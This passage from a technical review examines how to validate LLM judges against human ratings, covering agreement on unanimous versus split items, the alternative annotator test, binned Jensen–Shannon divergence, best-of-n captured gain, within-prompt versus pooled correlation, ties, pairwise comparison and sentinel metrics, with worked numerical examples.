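| Coherence, unanimous | 12% | 1.00 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.24 | 0.61, 0.62, 0.43 |
| Coherence, all different | 21% | 0.19 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.17 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.40 |
| Relevance, all | 100% | 0.40 | 0.25, 0.38, 0.35 | 0.53, 0.54, 0.39 |
| Relevance, unanimous | 14% | 1.00 | 0.30, 0.43, 0.36 | 0.69, 0.71, 0.49 |
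| Relevance, all different | 19% | −0.09 | 0.18, 0.32, 0.29 | 0.40, 0.42, 0.36 |

Across all the relevance ratings, Mistral agreed with the experts' median almost as well as the experts agreed with one another (0.38 against 0.40). It appeared much better than the experts on items where they all differed, but much worse on items where they were unanimous (0.43 against 1.00). Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy human labels create the illusion that judges approximate the human majority. They argue that if judges really approximated it, the gap would close on unanimous items.

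A simulation illustrates the argument. It creates two human labels for each item, varies the share of items on which the two match, and adds a labeler that chooses at random. When few of the human labels match, the random labeler appears to agree with people better than they agree with each other. As the share of matches grows, the random labeler's weakness becomes obvious.

With two equally common labels, the human α in a large sample is about 2u − 1, where u is the share of items with matching labels. The random labeler's α is about 0, so it looks better than the humans only when u is below one half. Two people with the same labeling habits would match at least half the time even if both chose labels at random. The simulation therefore describes a subset selected for disagreement, and does not show that a random labeler could look as good as ordinary raters over a whole dataset.

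### Why a fourth human would show the same gap

The experts' α is 1.00 on unanimous summaries only because those summaries were selected for having three matching expert ratings. The judge's rating played no part in the selection, so a fairer benchmark would be a fourth person whose rating also played no part.

Suppose four people each label items correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, and the two possible labels are equally common. Three of them serve as the human raters, and the fourth takes the place of the judge.

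| Labels from the three people | Share of items | Agreement between two of the three | Fourth person's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 52% | 100% | 79% |
| Split two to one | 48% | 33% | 68% |
| All items | 100% | 68% | 74% |

The fourth person appears better than the others on split items and much worse on unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues attribute this same pattern to the judges, so the pattern alone cannot show that a judge performs worse than a person.

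The published shares allow a rough version of the fairer comparison, in which we hold out one SummEval expert at a time and keep the summaries on which the other two agree. A unanimous summary always qualifies, while one with only two matching ratings qualifies a third of the time, when the held-out expert is the one who differs. For coherence, 12% of summaries are unanimous and 66% have two matching ratings, so the held-out expert matches the other two in 12/(12 + 66/3) = 35% of cases. For relevance the figure is 39%. The experts were often only a point apart, but we can't reasonably expect a judge to match unanimous experts every time when another expert would not.

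Elangovan and colleagues also used two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another. On MNLI, all five agreed on 58% of the items and four agreed on 25%. When four people agreed, the held-out fifth gave the same label in 58/(58 + 25/5) = 92% of cases. Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with the four in about 88% of the same cases. The gap is four percentage points, compared with 11 if the standard is perfect human agreement. On SNLI, the held-out person agreed in 91% of cases and Sonnet in 80%, so the gap is 11 points instead of 20. Sonnet was worse than a person on both datasets, as Elangovan and colleagues concluded, but by much less than in their comparison.

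The mix of ratings also changes when researchers split the data by agreement. Three different ratings from 1 to 5 cannot have a median of 1 or 5, so the group in which all three experts differ contains only medians from 2 to 4. This restriction of range lowers the judges' correlations. Unanimous ratings can be 1 or 5, and Elangovan and colleagues found that people agreed more on the extremes.

Spearman's ρ was higher on the unanimous summaries than on the full dataset for every judge and both criteria. Even for ROUGE-1, an older metric that counts words shared with a reference summary, ρ on coherence rose from 0.18 to 0.36. Less noise in the human ratings and a wider range could both contribute. But Mistral's α on coherence fell from 0.49 to 0.35, perhaps because the unanimous summaries included many 5s, which Mistral hardly ever gave.

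Splitting the data is still useful for finding errors. When five people independently give the same label, a judge that gives a different one is probably wrong, and a developer can read those cases. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) is a good example of how to interpret subsets. Its judges had a ρ of 0.23 to 0.41 on matching pairs of records and 0.78 to 0.87 on non-matching pairs. The paper points out that people scored every matching pair high, which by itself lowers a rank correlation.

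### Comparing a judge with a held-out person

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the held-out comparison into a statistical test:

1. Hold out one person and compare that person's rating of each item with the ratings of the remaining people.
2. Compare the judge's rating with the same remaining ratings.
3. Count how often the judge is at least as close to them as the held-out person, and how often the person is at least as close as the judge.
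4. Test whether the judge does at least nearly as well, with an allowance for the higher cost of human work.
5. Repeat for every person. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. On nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one combination of model and prompt passed.

This procedure requires the same people to rate all the items, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares α for the all-human and mixed panels. The judge passes only if disagreement, measured as 1 − α, grows by no more than a set margin (10% by default) in at least about 95% of the draws.

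On SummEval, the human panels had an average α of 0.60. Replacing one human rating with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised α to 0.65, while using GPT-5.6 Luna's lowered it to 0.52 and using the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's lowered it to 0.28. Gemini's result is impressive because the experts had seen some of each other's scores, which gave the human panels an advantage. Across 20 datasets, 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations passed when the prompt asked the judge to reason before answering.

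A judge that passes the test can replace one of the raters, but the ratings may still not be worth having. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass when the human α was below 0.1. They therefore recommend using the test only when α is at least 0.2.

A judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores even if the judge agrees with people less than they agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* tested 54 judges on both measures. It found a Pearson's r of at least 0.80 for 36 of them, but classed only 27 as agreeing with people at least as well as a typical person does.

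### Binned Jensen–Shannon divergence

Comparisons with a median or a majority treat one rating as correct. Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure that uses all the ratings instead. They put texts with the same human median into one bin, and then compare how often people and the judge gave each rating within that bin. With P(c) for the human share of rating c, M(c) for the judge's share and Q(c) for the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

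JS = ½ Σ P(c) log₂( P(c)/Q(c) ) + ½ Σ M(c) log₂( M(c)/Q(c) )

JS is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the people and the judge have no rating in common. The final measure averages JS across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of texts.

In one of the paper's examples, two texts each have a human median of 2. People gave text A ratings of 2, 2 and 3, and text B ratings of 1, 2 and 2. The judge gave text A ratings of 3 and 2, and text B ratings of 1 and 1.

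| Rating | Human share, P | Judge's share, M | Average, Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 4/6 | 1/4 | 0.458 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0.208 |

Both sums come to 0.14, so the divergence is 0.14. The paper gives 0.31 for this bin because its code uses natural logarithms and takes the square root. On that scale the maximum is 0.83 instead of 1. The published SummEval results probably use the same scale. Lower is better, and the results for coherence are 0.36 for Mistral, 0.39 for G-Eval and 0.51 for Sonnet.

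The measure cannot detect errors on individual texts that cancel out within a bin. If the judge had given A's ratings to B and B's to A, the shares and the divergence would be the same, but the judge would have given A a 1 both times, although no human rater did. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend reporting correlations as well.

The formula also ignores the order of the ratings. If people gave every text in a bin a 5, a judge that always gave 4 would get the worst possible value, as would one that always gave 1. The measure's values are hard to compare across levels of human agreement. Mistral's value on coherence rose from 0.36 on all summaries to 0.69 on unanimous ones. The human ratings in each unanimous bin are identical, so any variation in the judge's ratings counts against it.

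Elangovan and colleagues defend the binned measure with an example of three texts, which people rated (2, 2, 3), (1, 2, 2) and (2, 3, 3). A "good" judge gives 3, 1 and 2, each of which one person chose. A "poor" judge gives 1, 3 and 4, which nobody chose. Spearman's ρ with the human medians is 0 for the good judge and 0.87 for the poor one. On the binned measure, where lower is better, the good judge correctly does better, at 0.56 against 0.65. With the human averages, ρ is 0.5 for both judges. Much of the failure therefore comes from using medians, though even with averages ρ is no higher for the better judge.

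### When several ratings are acceptable

Two people can give a summary a 3 and a 4 for equally good reasons, but attenuation treats all disagreement as error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three sources of variation: differences in how people interpret the task, careless mistakes, and the need to choose one answer when several seem reasonable.

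Requiring a single rating can make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose people and a judge both consider 3 and 4 acceptable for a group of summaries. If people usually choose 4 and the judge usually chooses 3, their ratings rarely match, although they would have given the same answer if asked for every acceptable rating. Guerdan and colleagues call this list of acceptable ratings a response set. Collecting response sets lets researchers distinguish a judge that chooses differently among acceptable ratings from one that gives ratings people reject.

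The distinction can change which judge a developer selects. Guerdan and colleagues used five commercial models to label online comments as toxic or not. The judge they selected with the usual validation performed up to 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several acceptable answers. They measured how well each judge reproduced people's decisions about which content to block and their estimates of how common toxic content was. The study used yes-or-no labels, so the loss on five-point ratings could be larger or smaller.

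It takes less work to ask people about the judge's answer afterward. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbots, annotators first labeled the conversations independently. They then reviewed the cases where the judge had disagreed with them, saw its label and reasoning, and often found the label acceptable. *DyMT-ESB* warns against treating this as independent agreement, since the judge's reasoning may have persuaded them. Researchers could reduce that problem by hiding the reasoning and mixing the judge's labels with another person's, without saying which is which. The rate at which annotators accept the other person's labels would then be a benchmark for the judge.

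## Choosing the best of four chatbot answers

Developers can also use a judge to improve a chatbot's answers by generating several answers to the same prompt and showing the user the one the judge scores highest. Researchers call this best-of-n selection, where n is the number of answers. The quality of the selected answers directly measures the judge's usefulness, so researchers can check whether the correlation predicted it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a judge with a pooled r of 0.47 delivered only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought.

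### Captured gain and top-1 accuracy

Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four candidate answers. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The judge, which the paper identifies as GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg measured true quality using reference labels from 0 to 1 that an earlier project had stored with the answers. A language model, not people, had produced these labels.

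Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts for which the answer the judge scores highest is also the best one according to the reference labels. If several answers tie for the top score, the developer picks one of them at random. Picking at random from all four answers would find the best one 25% of the time.

Captured gain, which Landesberg calls recovery, also takes into account how much better the chosen answer is:

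captured gain = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best answer − random choice)

Each term is the average reference label over all prompts. The result is 0 for a judge that does as well as chance, 1 for a perfect judge, and negative for one that does worse than chance.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled r | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt r | 0.27 |
| Average within-prompt τ_b | 0.26 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
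| Captured gain | 21.0% |

Other figures in the paper imply that the average label was about 0.76 for a random choice, 0.78 for the judge's choice and 0.85 for the best answer. The judge therefore improved on random choice by about 0.02, out of a possible gain of about 0.09.

Landesberg computed the within-prompt r by subtracting each prompt's average score from its scores and its average label from its labels, then calculating one Pearson's r over all the differences. This method keeps the prompts on which the judge gave every answer the same score, which an average of separate per-prompt coefficients would leave out. It also gives more weight to prompts whose answers differ a lot.

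### Splitting the covariance into two parts

Pooled r can be much higher than within-prompt r because it also rewards the judge for recognizing which prompts get good answers. Let x be the judge's score, z the reference label, and x̄_p and z̄_p their averages over the answers to prompt p. Each score is the prompt's average plus a deviation from it, x = x̄_p + (x − x̄_p), and the same holds for z. The deviations add up to zero within each prompt, so the products of one side's averages with the other side's deviations cancel out. With equally many answers per prompt, this leaves

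Cov(x, z) = Cov(x̄_p, z̄_p) + average of Cov(x, z) within each prompt

The covariance of the prompt averages is large if the judge gives higher scores on prompts that tend to get better answers. It has no effect on selection, because adding the same number to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change which answer scores highest. Only the within-prompt covariance reflects whether the judge gives higher scores to the better answers to a prompt.

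Suppose an easy prompt and a hard one each have three answers, and two judges score them from 0 to 10:

| Answer | Reference rating | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, best | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Easy prompt, middle | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Easy prompt, worst | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Hard prompt, best | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Hard prompt, middle | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Hard prompt, worst | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Judge 1 always selects the worst answer and judge 2 always selects the best, but both have a pooled r of 0.63. For judge 1, the covariance is 4.00 between prompts and −0.67 within them, which adds up to 3.33. For judge 2, it is 0 between prompts and 0.67 within them. Judge 2's covariance is smaller, but its scores also vary less, so the two values of r are equal. Spearman's ρ is higher for judge 2 (0.61) than for judge 1 (0.41), but it is still clearly positive for a judge that always selects the worst answer.

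Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations turns the split into a formula for r:

r = √(b_x × b_z) × r_between + √(w_x × w_z) × r_within

b_x and b_z are the between-prompt shares of the variance of x and z, and w_x and w_z are the within-prompt shares. Landesberg reports that 74% of the judge's variance and 81% of the reference's lay between prompts, so the between-prompt weight is 0.77 and the within-prompt weight is 0.22. With a within-prompt r of 0.27, differences within prompts contribute 0.06 to the pooled r of 0.47, and differences between prompts contribute the other 0.41.

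With everything else unchanged, a judge with a within-prompt r of 0 would have a pooled r of 0.41, and one with a within-prompt r of 1 would have 0.63. On such data, pooled r is a poor measure of how well a judge selects answers, and even a scorer with no access to the answers can get a respectable value.

The weights depend on the dataset. Landesberg also used 512 math problems with 32 answers each, labeled correct or incorrect. Only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems, and the two coefficients were closer together, at 0.38 pooled and 0.30 within problems.

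### Predicting the captured gain

Under simple assumptions, captured gain equals the within-prompt correlation. Suppose labels and scores are both normally distributed within each prompt, with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The expected label of an answer with score s is then ρs. The judge selects the answer with the highest score, so the expected label of its choice is ρ times the expected highest score. Labels and scores have the same distribution, so the expected highest label equals the expected highest score. The judge therefore captures a share ρ of the possible gain.

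Landesberg tested five more judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Pooled r | Within-prompt r | Tied pairs | Captured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

The within-prompt r is within about six percentage points of the captured gain for every judge, while the pooled r is 11 to 23 points too high. But ranking the five judges by pooled r gives the same order as ranking them by captured gain, whereas ranking them by within-prompt r reverses Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. A developer who used pooled r to choose among these judges would have picked the best one but overestimated its captured gain.

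The simple rule does not hold on every dataset. On RewardBench 2, one judge had a within-prompt r of 0.63 and captured 87% of the possible gain from four answers. On HelpSteer2, a judge with a within-prompt r of 0.62 captured only 50% of the possible gain from two answers. Landesberg suggests that best-of-four selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt r of about 0.4, but that threshold may not apply to other data. Once the answers have reference labels, a developer can easily measure captured gain directly.

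A developer can raise pooled r without improving selection. Landesberg converted the judges' scores to the labels' scale with a function that never reverses their order. Pooled r rose by about 23% on average, but captured gain hardly changed because the highest-scoring answer generally stayed the same.

### The cost of tied scores

The main judge used only about 20 distinct scores and tied 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, compared with 16.1% for the reference labels. When neither the judge nor the labels tied, they agreed on 67.6% of pairs. Counting ties as half correct lowers the figure to 55.2%, barely better than chance.

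When the judge has to select an answer, ties lower the expected quality of the one the user gets. In an example from the paper, four answers have a quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the developer picks one at random, and the expected quality is 0.74 instead of 0.90. Landesberg reports that in 99% of prompts the highest-scoring answer shared its score with at least one other. Picking at random among the tied answers would therefore find the best one in at most about half of the prompts, even if it were always among them.

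A tie doesn't help a developer who must select one answer, unless the tied answers are equally good. Correlation doesn't reveal this problem, because the same ties can raise the coefficient, as they did with τ_b for G-Eval and some translation scorers.

The real judge tied so many pairs mainly because the answers to a prompt were similar and most of its scores fell on a few values. The small number of distinct scores mattered less. A judge that used 20 scores equally often and at random would tie only 5% of pairs. In Landesberg's simulation, a judge with continuous scores captured 57.6% of the gain, one with 20 levels captured 54.9%, and one with five levels captured 40.8%.

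Landesberg also rounded the judge's scores to 20 levels, found no change in captured gain and concluded that coarse scoring was not the whole explanation. This test is uninformative because the scores already had only about 20 values. Averaging five scores per answer is a better test. On 500 prompts, averaging cut the share with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29% but raised accuracy by only three percentage points, so much of the extra detail was probably noise.

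### Scoring answers separately or comparing them

A judge can also compare two answers directly, which researchers call pairwise judging. The judge in Landesberg's study did this for 7,000 pairs, choosing answer A, answer B or a tie. The table compares these choices with the scores the same answers received separately.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
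| Agreement with the labels on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Captured gain, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

A lower tie rate is an improvement only if the judge breaks ties more accurately than chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models compared the same answers repeatedly, and their choices often flipped on questions where their separate scores hardly differed. In Landesberg's data, however, direct comparison was 78.5% accurate on the 3,662 pairs that had tied on separate scores but had different labels. Accuracy was 66.3% when the labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

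*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence from programming problems, where unit tests determine which of two solutions is correct. Ten judges scored each solution separately from 1 to 5, and gave both solutions the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs. QwQ-32B scored the correct solution higher in 46% of pairs, lower in 7% and the same in the rest. With each tie counted as half correct, its accuracy was 69%, compared with 77% when it compared the solutions directly. By the same calculation, direct comparison was more accurate for all ten judges.

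The order of the answers can bias direct comparison. Jiang and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy could change by up to 14% depending on which solution came first. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), swapping the order of two pieces of creative writing reversed the judge's preference in 11% of pairs for Kimi-K2.6 and in 79% for GPT-4o-mini. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduces this bias but doubles the number of judgments.

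Good results on pairs may also fail to carry over to larger sets. Four answers form six pairs, and one wrong comparison can cost the best answer its place. Landesberg had two models judge all six pairs for each prompt and compared the results with separate scores:

| Judge | Prompts | Captured gain, separate scores | Captured gain, all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
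| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Direct comparison captured less of the gain and used more than twice as many tokens, but the samples are too small to show that it is worse in general. A larger test on 3,741 prompts favored direct comparison, at 51.3% against 20.7%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. Jiang and colleagues also found that two judges with almost the same accuracy on pairs of solutions, AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B, performed differently on sets of five. AceReason-Nemotron less often preferred the correct solution to every incorrect one, probably because the order of the solutions affected it more.

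### Who produced the scores and the labels

The reference labels come from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which describes them as quality scores from GPT-5. The 2026 study names the same version of GPT-5 as its judge. If both descriptions are right, the pooled r of 0.47 measures how well two sets of GPT-5 scores agreed.

The main judge's scores may have come from GPT-4.1-nano rather than GPT-5. According to the 2026 study, the judge ran at a temperature of 0, which minimizes random variation, but Landesberg and Narayan say this setting was not available for GPT-5. Their judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model. In another test in the 2026 study, GPT-4.1-nano had a pooled r of 0.49 and a within-prompt r of 0.29 with labels from GPT-5.2, almost the same as the main results. GPT-5 also captured 79.8% of the gain in the test on 40 prompts, far more than the 21.0%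 in the main study.

The split of the covariance and the loss from ties would still hold, because they apply to any judge. But the jump from 21.1% to 61.2% could then come partly from replacing a weak model with a strong one, which would also be the model that produced the labels. *CodeJudgeBench* is better evidence for direct comparison, because it tested the same models both ways against unit tests.

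Noise in the labels also makes the captured gain look smaller. Landesberg and Narayan collected one GPT-5 score per answer, and each score is partly random. The answer with the highest label therefore ranks highest partly by chance, which no judge can predict. Under the assumptions used above, a perfect judge would capture only √R of the measured gain, where R is the reliability of the labels within prompts. If R were 0.5, the maximum would be 71%. Scoring a sample of answers twice would show how large this effect is.

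### Easy candidates

Each prompt also had a fifth answer, which a model had written to be deliberately unhelpful. Landesberg left these answers out of the main analysis and then added them to see how the results changed:

| Answers | Pooled r | Agreement on untied pairs | Captured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four normal answers | 0.47 | 67.6% | 21.0% |
| With the unhelpful answer | 0.82 | 88.2% | 67.2% |

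Captured gain rises as sharply as the correlation, so measuring within prompts does not protect against an easy test set. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that judges are more accurate when two answers are further apart in the human ranking, and recommends reporting how difficult the pairs are. A developer should therefore test a judge on the kind of answers it will have to choose from, which are often several samples from one model. Landesberg tested this on 24 prompts and found a pooled r of 0.70 but a captured gain of only 2.2%. With so few prompts, the true gain could be quite different.

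Of the 7,000 pairs used to compare the two judging methods, 500 included an unhelpful answer. If both methods judged all 500 correctly, their agreement on the other pairs would be about 57% for separate scores and 79% for direct comparison, so the difference does not depend on these easy pairs. The easy pairs probably raised the captured gain more than agreement, because choosing the wrong answer in such a pair loses more of the possible gain.

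### When pooled correlation suits

Pooled correlation suits decisions that compare answers to different prompts. For example, a developer may want to send the day's worst answers to human reviewers or remove weak examples from a training set. The judge then has to give low scores to every answer to a hard prompt when all of them are poor, so its agreement with the human labels across prompts is useful.

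Landesberg also thinks pooled correlation is often appropriate for comparing whole models. However, if all the models answer the same prompts, comparing their average scores cancels out differences between prompts, so the correlation between those averages is more informative.

A judge that selects answers poorly can still rank models well. Landesberg and Narayan compared five model configurations using GPT-4.1-nano's average scores, which ordered 90.9% of the pairs correctly. Four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful configuration. If the judge always ordered those four correctly, it ordered about 85% of the other six correctly.

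### Benchmarks that measure agreement within prompts

Some recent benchmarks for judges leave out differences between prompts. In their benchmark of long texts, Chen and colleagues generally compute accuracy, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ_b separately for each prompt, then average the results. Their main measure is accuracy, which treats ties as acc_eq does. The best combination of model and prompt reached 0.67.

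*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges rank about seven answers to the same instruction. For most instructions, people checked whether each answer met each requirement, such as a word limit. One answer counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more, so nobody has to decide which requirements matter most. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest τ_b among the judges, at 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people.

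Wen and colleagues also checked whether their benchmark predicts how well judges select answers in practice. They found that its results correlated more strongly with best-of-n performance than the results of existing benchmarks did.

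## Twelve correlation measures compared, and the case for Pearson

Pooled correlation can favor a judge that selects answers poorly, but when Gao and colleagues compared 12 correlation measures, pooled Pearson's r came first on both main tests. Pearson's r is also the right statistic for combining a judge's scores with a small number of human ratings.

### How the comparison worked

The 12 measures combine r, ρ and τ_b with the four ways of grouping scores. Gao and colleagues split six collections of summaries, stories, dialogue, translations and descriptions of data into 30 datasets by rated criterion and source. They tested 32 scorers, of which 14 were older metrics and 18 were LLM judges. The judges were three GPT models, each used with three rating scales and with either one answer or the average of ten. On SummEval, no two measures ranked the scorers in the same order, and changing the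 grouping altered the ranking more than changing the coefficient did.

Nobody knows the true ranking of the scorers, so the researchers could not check which measure was right. They tested two other properties instead. The first is discriminative power, or how clearly a measure separates two scorers. For each of the 496 pairs of scorers, they did the following:

1. Compute the measure for both scorers and take the difference.
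2. For every answer, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two scorers' scores, then compute the difference again.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference was larger than the original one.

The result is the average p-value over all pairs, and lower is better. The second property is ranking consistency. To measure it, the researchers randomly split the prompts into two halves, ranked the scorers on each half, and computed Kendall's τ between the two rankings. They averaged τ over 1,000 splits, and higher is better.

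The table gives the average p-value first and the ranking consistency second.

| Grouping | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.107, 0.774 | 0.118, 0.770 | 0.125, 0.753 |
| Within prompt | 0.128, 0.768 | 0.150, 0.738 | 0.149, 0.739 |
| System averages | 0.136, 0.698 | 0.339, 0.485 | 0.381, 0.486 |
| Per system | 0.168, 0.653 | 0.180, 0.643 | 0.192, 0.618 |

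Pearson's r did better than both rank correlations in every grouping. Its advantage is largest for system averages, probably because the datasets cover only 5 to 16 systems. Five systems form ten pairs, so without ties τ_b can take only 11 values, and many of the 32 scorers must share a value. A tiny change in one average can also reverse the order of two nearly equal systems, which shifts ρ and τ_b a lot. Pearson's r changes only slightly because it uses the size of the differences between systems.

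Pooled r leads the next measures only slightly, and its lead varies between datasets. It had the lowest average p-value on 17 of the 30 datasets. It had the highest ranking consistency on only seven, although no other measure came first more often. On three of the four SummEval criteria, within-prompt r gave more consistent rankings than pooled r, for example 0.901 against 0.843 on coherence. On one dialogue criterion, whether a reply uses the facts supplied, the consistency of pooled r was −0.08, so the ranking on one half of the data did not help predict the ranking on the other half.

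Pooled r's advantage in discriminative power may not hold for translation. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) counted how many pairs of scorers each measure could separate at the 5% significance level on six WMT datasets. Within-prompt r separated more pairs than pooled r on all six. On English–German, for example, it separated 421 of 465 pairs, while pooled r separated 365. Pooled r still tended to give slightly more stable rankings.

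The 30 datasets also differ from the usual test of an LLM judge because none has a single five-point rating for each answer. Most human scores are averages over several raters, with 13 possible values on 12 of the datasets and as many as 401 on others. These averages are closer to a continuous scale, which suits Pearson's r.

### Why averaging more scores raised r and ρ

Gao and colleagues also tested how the measures change as a judge's scores become finer. They sampled ten scores per answer from each GPT model and averaged between one and ten of them. As they averaged more scores, r and ρ rose in every grouping except system averages, while Kendall's τ_b hardly changed in any grouping.

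They had expected a good measure to rise at least until the judge had as many possible scores as the human ratings, so they consider the flat result a weakness of τ_b. The gains for r were moderate. Averaged over the 30 datasets, GPT-4 Turbo's pooled r on the 1 to 5 scale rose from 0.51 with one score per answer to 0.55 with the average of ten, while its tie ratio fell from 0.45 to 0.18.

This is compatible with the finding that a judge with finer scores gets a lower ρ, because averaging also removes noise. Suppose a judge's scores have a stable part with a variance of 1, and random variation between runs adds a variance of 0.5. The noise multiplies r by √(1/1.5) = 0.82 with one score and by √(1/1.05) = 0.98 with the average of ten. If r would be 0.60 without noise, averaging therefore raises it from 0.49 to 0.59. A gain of that size can easily hide a penalty for breaking ties. The penalty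 is larger for τ_b, so the two effects may roughly cancel there, which would explain the flat result.

The penalty was also small on much of the data. The granularity test used SummEval, which has 13 possible human scores, and a WMT dataset with 251. If the tie ratio is the share of tied pairs, a judge without ties could reach a ρ of about 0.99 on SummEval's coherence ratings. On consistency, where ties are common, the maximum would be about 0.7. Gao and colleagues plot their results for SummEval as a whole, so gains on the other criteria could hide a loss on consistency.

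They also ran a simulation, which avoids the effect of averaging. They drew continuous scores for people and the judge, then divided each set into a chosen number of levels. Again r and ρ rose as the judge's number of levels increased. But the simulated human scores had 13 or 250 levels and no dominant one, so a judge without ties could still reach a ρ of about 0.98. The simulation does not cover a dataset in which 80% of the answers are rated 5.

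A researcher could separate the effect of averaging from the effect of finer scores by averaging ten scores per answer, computing ρ, then rounding the averages to the human scale and computing ρ again. Both versions use the same ten samples, so any difference would come from the ties and lost detail that rounding introduces. If rounding raised ρ on ratings that cluster at 5, the finer scores had been lowering it.

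### Scorers that never see the translation

Discriminative power and ranking consistency show how precise a measure is, but not whether it is correct. Suppose a researcher ignored the human ratings and ranked scorers by the average score they gave. Both halves of the data would produce almost the same ranking, so the consistency would be close to 1, but the ranking would not show how well the scorers judge quality.

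As a more realistic check, the organizers of WMT's 2024 comparison added three "sentinel" scorers, an idea from Perrella and colleagues. Developers train a sentinel on past human scores but withhold information that any useful scorer needs. One receives only the source text and another only the reference translation, so each gives the same score to every translation of a segment.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* reports that, among 26 scorers on English–German, the source sentinel ranked 13th by pooled r, at 0.262, and the reference sentinel ranked 15th, at 0.246. Both ranked above CometKiwi (0.229), which does compare each translation with its source, and BLEU (0.149), an older metric that counts matching word sequences. The source and reference sentinels ranked 20th and 18th on Japanese–Chinese, and 14th and 16th on English–Spanish.

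The sentinels do well because some source texts are harder to translate than others, and pooled r includes these differences between prompts. Neither sentinel can choose between two translations of the same sentence, but repeating the test on another half of the data would not reveal this, because their scores would predict difficulty about equally well there. Pooled r can therefore be consistently wrong about which scorer is better for selection.

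prismSrc, an actual scorer, shows a similar pattern. On English–German in 2023, it had a pooled r of 0.425 and ranked 19th of 34. When the researchers counted only differences between translations of the same segment, its correlation was −0.14, the lowest of all.

Pooled r was more reliable at the top of the 2024 ranking. The top four scorers for English–German were the same whether the researchers used pooled r or only the differences within segments, and XCOMET was first both times.

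### Pairwise difference Pearson

The measure that counts only differences within segments is called pairwise difference Pearson, or PDP. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, let Δx be the difference between the judge's two scores and Δz the difference between the human ratings. Then

PDP = Σ ΔxΔz / √( ΣΔx² × ΣΔz² )

where the sums cover all such pairs in the dataset. Here are two prompts with three answers each:

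| Pair | Human ratings | Judge scores | Δz | Δx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, A and B | 5, 3 | 8, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Prompt 1, A and C | 5, 1 | 8, 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Prompt 1, B and C | 3, 1 | 5, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Prompt 2, D and E | 5, 5 | 7, 8 | 0 | −1 |
| Prompt 2, D and F | 5, 4 | 7, 9 | 1 | −2 |
| Prompt 2, E and F | 5, 4 | 8, 9 | 1 | −1 |

The products add up to 33 and the squares to 26 and 60, so PDP = 33/√(26 × 60) = 0.84. The judge orders the first prompt's answers perfectly and gets the second prompt's order wrong, so r is 1 for the first prompt and −0.87 for the second, an average of only 0.07. PDP is much higher because the judge's mistakes are on answers that people rated almost the same. Pairwise accuracy with ties counts every pair equally, so without calibration it is 3/6.

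Pearson's r over the differences between all pairs of answers in a dataset equals pooled r, because taking differences doubles the covariance and both variances. PDP is the same calculation using only pairs of answers to the same prompt. If every prompt has the same number of answers, PDP equals the within-prompt r that Landesberg calculated by subtracting each prompt's average.

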